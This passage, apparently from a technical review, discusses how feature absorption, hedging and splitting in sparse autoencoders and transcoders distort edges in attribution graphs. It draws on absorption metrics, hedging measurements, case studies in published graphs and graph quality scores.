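The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but they expect that an F1 step from 0.01 to 0.05, or a lead from 0.5 to 3.0, would work about as well. Most of the absorbing latents they found had a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, so the "short" latent is typical.

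Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and at low L0. The paper shows these trends in plots and doesn't state average rates. The rate varied widely between letters and had no obvious pattern across layers.

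At low L0, the best latent for a letter rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. At high L0, it caught most of the right words but also fired on wrong ones. In a graph, missed words would remove true edges, and wrong firings would add false ones. The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best L0 differed by letter, and no SAE matched the probe.

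In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that the model named. They zeroed the main latent for the true letter and activated the main latent for another one. On average, this worked better with the narrower SAEs, but results for individual words ranged from complete success to no effect. Absorption would explain some of the failures, because zeroing a latent that is already off removes nothing.

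### What the absorption rate misses

The measured absorption rate is probably too low, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. It includes a token only if the main latents are completely off and a single other latent dominates. If two latents share the letter's direction, neither may have a large enough lead for the token to be counted.

The absorption rate doesn't count partial absorption. This is a serious omission, because partial absorption was the usual outcome in the toy model whose parent feature varied in strength. For inputs with partial absorption, the rate would be zero even though most of the parent's edge had moved to the child's latent.

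The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Around layer 18, attention heads copy the letter from the word's own token to the final token, where the model gives its answer. Ablating a latent at the word's token in later layers therefore has almost no effect on the answer, whether or not the latent absorbed anything. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in these layers, but they can't show that it affects the model's behaviour.

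How much this limit matters for attribution graphs depends partly on the prompt. On a first-letter prompt, late absorption at the word's token would distort few important paths, because by then the answer no longer depends much on that token. On another prompt, the model might still use the general feature in a late layer, and absorption there could redirect an important edge without the metric detecting it.

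### A score for every layer

Chanin and colleagues sketched a looser metric in an appendix, which replaces the ablation with a calculation. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and probe direction $\mathbf{p}$, the share of the letter's direction that latent $i$ supplies is

$$\frac{a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{p}} .$$

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of SAE benchmarks by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, adopted this approach. Its absorption score works at every layer and includes partial absorption and cases where several latents share the letter. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) likewise write that the benchmark measures each latent's contribution to the probe directly, whereas the 2024 metric ablates the latent.

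This brings the measurement closer to an edge weight. Ignoring normalisation, the numerator equals the edge weight from latent $i$ to a target at the same token whose encoder is $\mathbf{p}$. The score therefore describes how a dictionary would divide the input to an ideal "starts with S" detector among its latents. But the model may not contain such a detector, and the later latents in a real graph would have their own faults.

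Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, report some of the most recent scores for mean and full absorption. They trained SAEs with 24,576 latents and an L0 of about 120 on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, and also tested an existing SAE for layer 8 of Mistral-7B. Mean absorption is the average contribution of other latents where the main latents don't fully account for the feature. Full absorption is how often all the main latents are effectively off while another latent supplies a substantial part of the feature.

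| SAE | Property | Mean absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK | First letter | 25.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK | Ten concept families | 55.2% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | First letter | 66.1% | 17.0% |

A strict count can leave out much of the absorption, as the Mistral-7B row shows. If both figures cover the same tokens, full absorption on 17% of them can contribute at most 17 percentage points to the mean. The other 49 points or more must come from tokens where the main latents were still weakly active, or where several latents each supplied a small part.

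The concept families make the evidence less dependent on spelling. As the LessWrong post *looking for feature absorption automatically* points out, the 2024 study covered only first letters, for which probes are easy to train. A latent for deceptive behaviour could similarly fail to activate on some examples, but researchers have no equally simple way to list the examples where it should activate. Dalili and Mahdavi tested families including weekdays, countries, colours and animals on natural text. The families' higher scores suggest that first letters are not an unusually bad case.

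However, the family scores may combine absorption with splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that some families are not a single direction with child features attached. In Mistral-7B, for example, the months form a ring, and they found 77 SAE latents that respond to month names. Because each SAE latent writes only one direction, an SAE needs many of them to cover such a ring. There may then be no general "month" latent that fails to fire, and a graph would be more likely to split one edge into several than to assign it to the wrong feature. Their own method, which gives each unit several directions, had lower scores for both letters and families.

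The trend with width has held up since 2024. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page reports that absorption worsened as SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents for every design tested except Matryoshka SAEs, whose latents form nested groups.

The newer projection score may also over-report absorption, because a latent can contribute to a probe's direction even if the model never uses that direction. kubadvorak's blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* compared the two metrics on whether a word is capitalised. The projection score was 0.12, compared with 0.03 for random directions, but the ablation metric found no absorption on any of 727 candidate tokens in Gemma 2 2B. This is a small effect for one property, but if no later component uses the direction, there is no true edge to distort, and the score would exaggerate the harm to a graph.

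*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that the SAEBench metrics vary more between repeated runs on the same SAE, and distinguish SAEs less well, than researchers had assumed. A difference of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one dictionary has less absorption than another, though the scores are better evidence that absorption is common. Scores from different sources may also run in opposite directions, because SAEBench publishes one minus the absorption score, so that higher is better, while some papers report the score itself.

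### Measuring hedging by adding latents

Hedging is harder to detect, because the feature that contaminates a latent has no latent of its own. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues get around this by adding latents to the dictionary. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, and a new latent takes over that feature, the old latent should lose that part.

They start with a trained SAE of $L$ latents and make a copy with 64 extra latents. They then continue training both versions on the same tokens, so that any difference between them comes from the extra latents. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ be the difference between the two versions of decoder $i$, with all decoders at length one. The hedging degree is

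$$h=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\|-\|P_{\text{rand}}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\|\Big),$$

where $P_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the space spanned by the 64 new decoders and $P_{\text{rand}}$ onto the space spanned by 64 random ones. The second term is necessary because decoders drift during training, and any drift will overlap a little with 64 directions. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, 64 random directions capture about a sixth of the length of an unrelated vector. A value of $h$ above zero means that the old decoders changed along the new ones by more than this accidental amount.

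The metric uses decoders because a new child latent that absorbs part of the parent changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder.

This reasoning doesn't cover a new latent for a parent feature. Suppose an SAE has latents for many individual words that start with S but none for "starts with S". Each of these latents also writes the "starts with S" direction, because its word always starts with S. If the SAE then gains a "starts with S" latent but absorption keeps it off on those words, the old latents' decoders don't change. The hedging degree would be zero, although each old latent still writes a second feature.

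Chanin and colleagues measured the hedging degree of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens, added the new latents, and then trained it on another 250 million. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they tested widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging fell steeply as width increased and was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, but no SAE reached zero. L0 mattered less, although BatchTopK SAEs had somewhat more hedging when very few latents could be active. BatchTopK SAEs also had more hedging than SAEs with an L1 penalty, which fits the finding in toy models that an L1 penalty can prevent blending between positively correlated features.

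These widths are relevant to attribution graphs because the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base has 32,768 latents per layer, which is inside the range where every SAE had some hedging. The comparison is rough because a CLT also uses latents from earlier layers to reconstruct each MLP's output, so it has more latents available than the width of one layer suggests.

The hedging degree is more useful for comparing SAEs than for correcting a graph. It measures the average length of a change in the decoders, not the share of latents that are mixed or the effect on a later latent, so it can't be used to calculate how wrong an edge would be. It also detects only the mixing that 64 new latents can reveal, and a language model may have many more features without a latent.

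In one case study of such mixing, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents and continued training. The new latent learned to fire on links to CSS files, the stylesheets that control a web page's appearance. Of the old latents, latent 3094 lost the most of the new latent's direction. It responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets. Since "rel" can also link other kinds of file, CSS links are roughly a child of "rel", as the theory of hedging predicts.

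Before the addition, a later latent that reads "CSS link" would have received some input from latent 3094 whenever "rel" appeared, even when "rel" linked something other than CSS. A graph would have shown this input as an edge from "rel", and an error node would have had to cancel it. The researchers chose latent 3094 because it changed the most, so an average latent would show a smaller effect.

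### Has anyone measured these errors in transcoders?

Absorption has been measured on transcoders, but only in a limited way. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, reports SAEBench's absorption score for SAEs and for skip transcoders, which are transcoders with an additional linear map from the MLP's input to its output. Lower scores mean less absorption.

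| Layer | SAE | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.3 ± 20.2 | 28.6 ± 13.3 |
| 14 | 33.1 ± 19.4 | 25.0 ± 18.4 |

The transcoders had lower scores at both layers, but the gaps are about 8 points and the spreads are 13 to 20. The paper says there is no reason to expect transcoders to do better on absorption. The two kinds of dictionary also differed greatly in accuracy, with the SAEs explaining about 17% of the variance and the skip transcoders about 70%. The linear map can also carry some of the letter's direction without any latent, which may leave less for the latents to absorb. The scores therefore support the prediction that transcoders absorb features too, but not the conclusion that they absorb less than SAEs.

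An older comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues weakly suggests that transcoders may absorb less than SAEs. They inspected 50 latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the MLP's input, and could interpret 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's. Among the interpretable latents, 6 from the transcoder and 16 from the SAE seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. Absorbing latents in the first-letter task are often of this kind. But a single-token latent doesn't necessarily absorb anything, and the sample was small.

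No one seems to have published an absorption score for a CLT, or a hedging degree for any kind of transcoder. The evidence that CLTs absorb features is still Ameisen and colleagues' example of a latent for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles.

### Why the SAE metrics need changing

An SAE's input is also its target, as *Sparse Transformer* points out, while a transcoder has to map one space to another. The absorption metrics use a single probe both to identify which tokens a latent should fire on and, through the probe's direction, to measure how much of the letter each latent writes. A transcoder therefore needs two probes, one for the MLP's input and one for its output.

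The second probe may have little to find. If the residual stream already contains "starts with S", the MLP may add almost nothing in that direction. For a transcoder, the share that latent $i$ supplies becomes

$$\frac{a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}_{\text{out}}}{\mathbf{y}\cdot\mathbf{p}_{\text{out}}},$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ is the MLP's output. When the denominator is near zero, tiny contributions can look like enormous shares. A sensible metric would have to exclude those tokens, or measure contributions in absolute terms.

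The ablation metric might miss real absorption in transcoders because it requires one latent's effect to lead by at least 1.0. The latents of a residual-stream SAE represent everything the model has accumulated up to that layer, while a transcoder's latents represent only what one MLP adds. Ablating a transcoder latent leaves the letter information from earlier layers intact, so its effect on the answer should usually be smaller.

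Even a correct score wouldn't show whether the graph is wrong, because a transcoder latent that reads "short" and writes "starts with S" may be reproducing a word-by-word lookup that the MLP itself performs.

The hedging degree is easier to adapt, since researchers can also add latents to a transcoder and continue training. But it measures decoders, and a hedged transcoder latent can read two features in one ratio and write them in another. The measurement would therefore detect false edges out of the latent but could underestimate false edges into it. Measuring the encoders as well would help, but absorption also changes encoders, so the result would mix the effects of hedging and absorption. For a CLT, researchers would have to repeat the measurement for the decoder at every later layer.

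### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) measured whether transcoder latents correspond to anything in the MLP. It compared 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the models' own neurons. A latent counted as a copy of a neuron if its encoder was similar to the neuron's input direction and its decoder to the neuron's output direction, with both cosine similarities above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7.

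Copies were a minority of the latents but were active very often. In the Gemma 3 transcoders two thirds of the way through the model, they made up 5.9% of the latents for the 1B model and 37.1% for the 27B model, but 57.9% and 82.8% of all activations. In attribution graphs, they accounted for at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder tested except one. In early layers, they made up at most a third of the nodes.

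These latents can be compared with the MLP, a check that SAE studies lack. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of each transcoder with that of its MLP, as Olah had proposed. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was about 0.3. The latents that copy neurons gave the same figure on their own, while all the other latents together reached only about 0.05. So the other latents depend on their inputs in ways that barely resemble the MLP. Absorption would produce this mismatch, but so would many other faults, including arbitrary directions left over from initialisation.

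Copies fired only about a third as often as their neurons. Most of the difference seems to come from the transcoder dropping weak neuron activations, rather than from holes like the one at "short". A neuron's activation predicted whether its copy would fire, with a median AUC of at least 0.977. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen token where the copy fires has a higher neuron activation than a randomly chosen token where it doesn't.

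Absorption barely changes AUC. Suppose a latent should fire on 1% of tokens, and absorption stops it from firing on a quarter of those. The missed tokens are about 0.25% of the tokens where the latent is off, so they can lower the AUC by less than 0.003. To detect absorption, a researcher would have to look only at tokens with high neuron activation and check how often the copy fails to fire there.

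A latent that copies a neuron can also represent more than one feature. One neuron in Gemma 3 4B fires on both "red" and "transparent", and a Gemma Scope latent that copies it does too. The transcoder is reproducing a mixture that already exists in the model, so this isn't hedging, though it looks similar. The latent's edges could accurately describe what the neuron does and still mislead a researcher who had labelled the latent "red".

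Shabalin and Piotrowski use "absorption" to mean the probability that, when a latent fires, the neuron closest to it is among the 128 most active in the layer. They note that this is unrelated to missing parent latents, so it does not measure feature absorption. The value was 0.63 for a Gemma Scope transcoder, against roughly 0.01 by chance. A high value is a good sign because it means that the latent tracks its neuron.

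They also say that feature absorption in the usual sense doesn't appear in their transcoders by default. This seems to conflict with the scores of 25 to 29 for skip transcoders in a paper that Shabalin also co-wrote. The choice of layer may explain the difference. Most of their transcoders model layer 22 of the 34 layers in Gemma 3 4B, where copies of neurons are common. Absorption may be more frequent in early layers, where copies are rarer and transcoders have many latents for specific word pairs such as "social security". Nobody seems to have tested this by running one absorption metric on a transcoder for every layer of the same model.

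## What researchers have observed in attribution graphs

Absorption and hedging scores describe a dictionary but don't show what a finished graph looks like. Users of the website Neuronpedia had generated over 7,000 attribution graphs by the time of *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several AI organisations. A few published graphs contain patterns that splitting, absorption or hedging would produce. These graphs were made with transcoders, so their edges are directly relevant, but most of the patterns have other possible explanations, including that the model really works the way the graph shows.

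### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

Ameisen and colleagues looked for a general "say 'during'" latent in their CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found that each latent fired on only some of them. Latents seemed to be less general in larger CLTs.

The researchers give this as an example of feature splitting. It fits the definition because several specific latents cover what we might have expected one general latent to cover. Each may still represent something sensible, such as one kind of context in which people write "during".

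Absorption could have produced the same result. Suppose the CLT had a general latent that absorption silenced on one prompt in ten. If this happened independently on each prompt, the latent would have only a $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, chance of being active on all twelve. If absorption silenced it on one prompt in five, the chance would be 7%. A test that requires a latent to be active on every prompt therefore can't distinguish a general latent that is occasionally silenced from no general latent at all.

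Counting how many of the twelve prompts each latent was active on would help distinguish absorption from splitting. A latent active on eleven prompts, with a more specific one active on the twelfth, would suggest absorption, while a dozen latents active on two or three prompts each would suggest splitting. The trend with dictionary size doesn't distinguish them, since wider dictionaries have more of both. The decoders don't either, because any latent that promotes "during" has to write toward that word's logit.

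Whether any edge is wrong depends on what Haiku does internally, which nobody knows. If Haiku has a single "say 'during'" feature, the true graph for every prompt has an edge from that feature to the logit. The CLT's graphs replace that edge with edges from different latents on different prompts, and with duplicate edges wherever several of these latents are active together. But Haiku may have no such feature, and different contexts may converge only at the logit, in which case the CLT's edges could be correct.

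### Rhymes for "bent"

Duplicated edges are a more immediate concern when a model has to find a rhyme for "bent", because several latents are active at once. Lindsey and colleagues report that models seem to use latents that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with latents dedicated to the "-ent" rhyme. They don't name the model or the transcoder, and they say it is unclear whether the model combines several rough heuristics or the transcoder has split one feature.

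If the model combines heuristics, the edges from these latents to the output are all real, and grouping the latents would hide separate mechanisms. If the transcoder instead split a single rhyme feature, the edges are duplicates of one edge, and grouping the latents would correct the graph.

The labels don't fit ordinary splitting very well. In ordinary splitting, a latent for "-ent" might split into one for nouns such as "tent" and one for verbs such as "sent". But "-nt" is broader than the rhyme, since it includes "want" and "hunt". Words ending in "-en" or "-es" don't rhyme with "bent". Either the labels are imprecise or something other than simple splitting is happening.

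Full absorption doesn't fit well either. "Ends in -ent" is a child of "ends in -nt", so full absorption would keep the "-nt" latent inactive whenever the "-ent" latent was active, but the review describes the two kinds of latent as working together. Partial absorption is still possible, and would move some of the weight of the "-nt" edge to the "-ent" latent.

Graphs for other rhymes could help distinguish separate features from feature splitting. If the "-nt" latent is also active in graphs for rhymes with "hunt", and the "-en" latent in graphs for rhymes with "pen", they probably represent separate features. If they appear only for words like "bent", splitting becomes more likely.

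### Choosing a later year

In GPT-2 Small, researchers can compare an attribution graph with a circuit found without a dictionary. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to predict a two-digit number greater than 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien identified MLP neurons that suppress years below the starting year and promote years above it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines the same task with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

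Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT with 49,152 latents per layer and an L0 of 79. It built the graph for the 1711 prompt and took the 16 latents with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely outputs. It then calculated how strongly each latent promoted every possible answer in about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years. This number is the weight of the edge from the latent to the answer's logit, apart from the frozen normalisation and any route through attention heads.

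| Latent | Starting years with an effect | Answers promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all, with little variation | Above 12, especially above 60 |
| 451291 | Some, with no effect for others | Mostly above 39 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low numbers |

The neurons found in 2023 compare the two years over a wide range. The CLT seems to split this comparison between latents that promote large numbers almost regardless of the starting year and latents that respond to only a few starting years. Latent 425104 promotes 62 even when the starting year is 90. Goodfire says the narrowest latents look like special-case lookups and suspects that many similar ones would appear for other starting years.

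If the neurons are taken as the reference, an edge from latent 349410 would be misattributed, because the edge makes a general comparison look like a rule about the number 11. Absorption is one possible cause, but the more general latents 425104 and 451291 were both active on the 1711 prompt, so neither was fully absorbed there.

Latent 451291 is a better candidate for absorption at other starting years. It looks fairly general but has no effect for certain years, which is the pattern absorption would produce. Goodfire chose its latents from the 1711 graph alone, so its analysis couldn't show whether specific latents take over in those gaps. Graphs for the years where latent 451291 is inactive could show this. The gaps might also have a simpler cause, such as an input that falls just below the latent's threshold.

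Choosing latents from one prompt may also make the CLT look narrower than it is. The 2023 study selected neurons by combining results from many prompts, which favours neurons that are useful for many starting years. Goodfire says that doing the same for the CLT might remove some distracting latents and give a cleaner circuit. The neurons aren't a perfect reference either, since one neuron can carry several features, though each neuron's inputs and outputs are known exactly.

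### Adding with a table or a circle

Addition graphs raise a problem that the three kinds of edge error don't cover. Ameisen and colleagues' Haiku graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" has one path for the last digit and two for the approximate size of the sum. On the last-digit path, the lookup latent for 6 and 9, described earlier, excites latents for sums ending in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence from Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, which looks quite different from using a lookup table. The last digit of $a$ corresponds to an angle of $36a$ degrees on a circle, and adding two numbers adds their angles. For 6 and 9, the angles are 216° and 324°, which add up to 540°. That is the same position as 180°, or the digit 5. The circle handles every pair of digits with two coordinates, while a lookup table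 needs up to 100 entries. Lindsey and colleagues say transcoders can "shatter" such geometry because their training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape.

However, the table and the circle don't necessarily conflict. Suppose a latent computes

$$\cos(36^\circ a-216^\circ)+\cos(36^\circ b-324^\circ)$$

and has a threshold of 1.9. The sum is 2 when $a$ ends in 6 and $b$ ends in 9, and at most 1.81 for any other pair of digits, so the latent fires for that pair alone. A lookup latent can therefore read its entry straight from the circle. Ameisen and colleagues also note that some of their important latents resemble neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark described with thresholded sums of waves.

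The edge from "ends in 6" to the lookup latent may be accurate for 36+59. But the graph doesn't show that the model would handle 37+59 by moving along the same circle, because that prompt activates a different lookup latent. An edge can be called missing, duplicated or misattributed only by comparison with a reference graph of separate features that are on or off, which a circle doesn't provide.

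The addition graph shows no sign of full absorption on the last-digit path, because the general latents for sums ending in 5 are active and receive an edge from the specific latent. But it does show how a wrong label can lead a reader to misattribute an edge whose weight is correct. The researchers at first labeled a lookup latent for 6 and 9 as a latent for sums ending in 5, based on examples of ordinary text. They could correct such mistakes by plotting each latent's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, a complete check that few other tasks allow.

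### From Dallas straight to Austin

Graphs for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" contain a more direct candidate for absorption. Lindsey and colleagues describe "Texas" latents activating in Gemma 2 2B, followed by "say Austin" latents. The graph also has shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin.

The model may have learned to associate Dallas with Austin, in which case the shortcut is real. But "Dallas" is also a child feature of "in Texas" when it refers to the city. If a "Dallas" latent had partly absorbed its parent, it would write the Texas direction itself, and its edge to "say Austin" would carry some of Texas's effect. Because Texas latents are active, full absorption by a single latent is ruled out, but partial absorption is not.

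No one seems to have tested this. A researcher could estimate the Texas direction with a probe, remove it from the "Dallas" latent's decoder and recalculate the edge to "say Austin". If the edge lost most of its weight, the shortcut would really be the two-step path with its middle node missing.

### What supernodes repair

Researchers usually deal with similar latents by grouping them into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge from a source group $S$ to a target group $T$ as

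$$E_{S\to T}=\frac{\sum_{t\in T}x_t\sum_{s\in S}A'_{s\to t}}{\sum_{t\in T}x_t},$$

where $A'_{s\to t}$ is the edge between two individual nodes and $x_t$ is the fraction of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. The formula adds up the edges from all the sources and averages the result over the targets.

The right way to merge duplicate latents is to sum the edges over the sources and average over the targets. Suppose three latents for "Digital" send edges of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to a latent for "say a word starting with D". The group's edge is 0.6. If the target is also split into two latents that each receive a total of 0.6, the average is still 0.6, whereas adding all six edges would give 1.2.

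The formula doesn't cover a silent parent, because it includes only nodes already in the graph. Relabelling can hide the problem without solving it. In the earlier Python example, a researcher who noticed the absorption could put the "in a return statement" latent in a supernode called "in a function", and its edge to the later latent $T$ would then have the right label. But the supernode's input would still come from "return" instead of "def".

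Absorption may have removed a node from the acronym graph that Ameisen and colleagues use to explain supernodes. In their simplified diagram, the path for "Digital" runs from latents for the word to latents for saying its first letter, with no "starts with D" node in between, even though they point out that the first letter is the only thing about "Digital" that matters on this prompt. The node would be missing if the word latents had absorbed the "starts with D" feature, as the "short" latent absorbed "starts with S" in an SAE. But according to Ameisen and colleagues, the edge represents attention heads that write to a subspace that later MLPs amplify, so the heads may extract the letter directly from the word. A "starts with D" latent may also have fallen below the pruning threshold.

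### What supernodes lose

Grouping can also hide real differences between latents. A note in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, describes a prompt that asks for the colour of grass in one word. Several CLT latents respond to the word "green" and to related contexts. They look alike by the usual descriptions, but latents this similar often have different effects on the model's output, which a single "green" supernode would hide.

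Opposite effects are worse because they cancel in the sum. If one member of a group excites a later latent by 0.5 and another inhibits it by 0.5, the group's edge to that latent is zero. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues want the members of a group to affect later nodes in the same direction.

Researchers also keep some latents with unrelated meanings in a group if one of those meanings fits the prompt. The group for Michael Jordan includes a latent that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. How researchers group latents depends on the claim they want to illustrate, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the process is subjective and probably loses information. Grouping also makes prompts harder to compare, because different members of what seems to be one category may be active on each.

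### Automatic grouping

Annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*). Automatic methods are much faster, but they also start with the nodes in the graph, so they miss silent latents too.

Probe prompting groups latents by how they behave on a few related prompts. The first version, the 2025 post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, checked its groups only by graph metrics and stability across prompts. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) also tested groups with interventions. It used a public CLT for Gemma 2 2B with about 2.5 million latents.

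For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model wrote a few probe prompts, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". The pipeline recorded the token on which each latent peaked in each probe, then used fixed rules to assign roles. It labeled a latent a detector for a content word if the latent peaked on that word in at least 80% of the probes. It labeled a later-layer latent a "say Austin" latent if the latent peaked on words like "is" just before "Austin". Latents with the same role and name formed a supernode.

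The method placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 latents in eight supernodes, which accounted for 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output. A human-made version used 21 latents in five supernodes and accounted for 30% of the influence. The two worked almost equally well for changing the model's answer. When Birardi and Paulo suppressed the latents for another state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, the model switched to Austin for 40 of 49 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human-made groups, and none with random latents.

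This shows that the groups carry the concepts in their names, but not that each edge has the right source. A "Dallas" latent that had absorbed "Texas" would help the switch succeed. The probes could have exposed some absorption, because they show where a latent fires. But the method probes only latents that are active on the original prompt, so it misses a parent latent that is inactive there. A researcher could instead look for latents that respond to Texas in most of the probes but are inactive on the original prompt. These latents would need further checks, since a latent can also be inactive because the model suppresses it.

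Grouping latents by their causes and effects sounds more promising, since an absorbing latent has some of the same effects as its parent. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) does this for MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though its method would also work with transcoder latents. It measures how much each prompt token contributes to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output, then groups neurons that are similar on both measures. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the outputs, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method.

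Arora and colleagues compare two units only on prompts where both appear in the graph, and set their similarity to zero if they never appear together. Under full absorption, the parent and child latents by definition never fire together, so their similarity would be zero even if they had identical effects on later layers. The same would be true of split latents that never fire together, such as those for uppercase and lowercase "L". The method could still group such a pair through a third latent that resembles both.

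Patel and colleagues use a simpler method, in which a language model groups the latents based on short descriptions of them. Using per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, they tested 100 questions like the Dallas one and found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, the grouping step missed suitable latents, and in the third, the pruned graph had none. Absorption could explain the third case, but so could pruning, or the model may have answered without the intermediate step.

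A method that groups latents by their descriptions is also affected by mistakes in those descriptions. It would probably leave a latent described as "the word 'short'" out of a group for "starts with S". Patel and colleagues found that, on arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

### No published example of hedging

Researchers do not appear to have identified transcoder hedging in any published attribution graph, but the evidence from SAEs gives little reason to think that transcoders are free of it.

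Some of the odd latents in published graphs could result from feature hedging, but the evidence is weak. The latent that responds to both "synergy" and Michael Jordan is a mixture, but hedging mixes correlated features, and these two have no obvious connection. Goodfire's graph contains a latent that promotes even answers after odd starting years and also fires on "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites, and nobody has shown that it blends two separate features.

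The rhyme latents for "-en" and "-es" are perhaps the best candidates for hedging. If the model represents the vowel in "bent" but the transcoder has no latent for it, latents for endings that often contain that vowel might each partly encode it. They would then activate for "bent" and send it several weak edges with misleading labels. A researcher could test this conjecture by adding latents to the transcoder, as Chanin and colleagues did with SAEs, and checking whether a new latent for the vowel takes over part of those edges.

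## Interventions and comparisons between graphs

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers check attribution graphs indirectly, and a graph with edges distorted by absorption can pass most of these checks. Most papers report how little of a graph depends on error nodes. Many also report interventions, which change a latent inside the model and test whether later latents respond as the graph predicts. A few compare graphs built from different dictionaries.

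### What the two graph scores measure

The usual scores are the replacement score and the completeness score. Both use the influence calculation described earlier, in which edges lose their signs and the edges into each node are rescaled to sum to 1. Let $B_{t,v}$ be the combined strength of all paths from node $v$ to the output logit $t$. Only token embeddings and error nodes have no inputs, so every full path starts at one of them, and their influences sum to 1. In the notation of Zhuo and colleagues, the replacement score is the share that starts at embeddings:

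$$\text{Replacement}=\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{embeddings}} B_{t,e}.$$

For the completeness score, let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s direct input that comes from latents and embeddings instead of error nodes. Then

$$\text{Completeness}=\frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\,f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}},$$

where $v$ runs over the latents and the logit, and the logit has weight 1.

Errors compound along a path in the replacement score but not in the completeness score. In a chain of five edges where every node gets 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from an error node, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is $0.9^5\approx0.59$. The four CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base have scores close to these on a shared set of 100 prompts.

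| How the CLT chooses active latents | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a sparsity penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Fixed number in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| One budget for a whole batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| One budget per token, shared by all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

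The JumpReLU CLT reconstructs the model worst but comes second on both scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its high replacement score to its larger number of active latents, which give influence more paths around the error nodes. A higher score therefore doesn't require more accurate latents.

A better match to the model's output also does not guarantee a higher replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 so that the full replacement model, without error terms, would imitate the original model's predictions. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

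### Why wrong edges can score well

The replacement score adds up the influence of all the embeddings, so it doesn't depend on which embedding the influence comes from. In the Python example, a clean transcoder gives a path from "def" to the later latent $T$, while an absorbing transcoder gives one from "return" to $T$. Both graphs score 1 on replacement and completeness, although they have no path in common.

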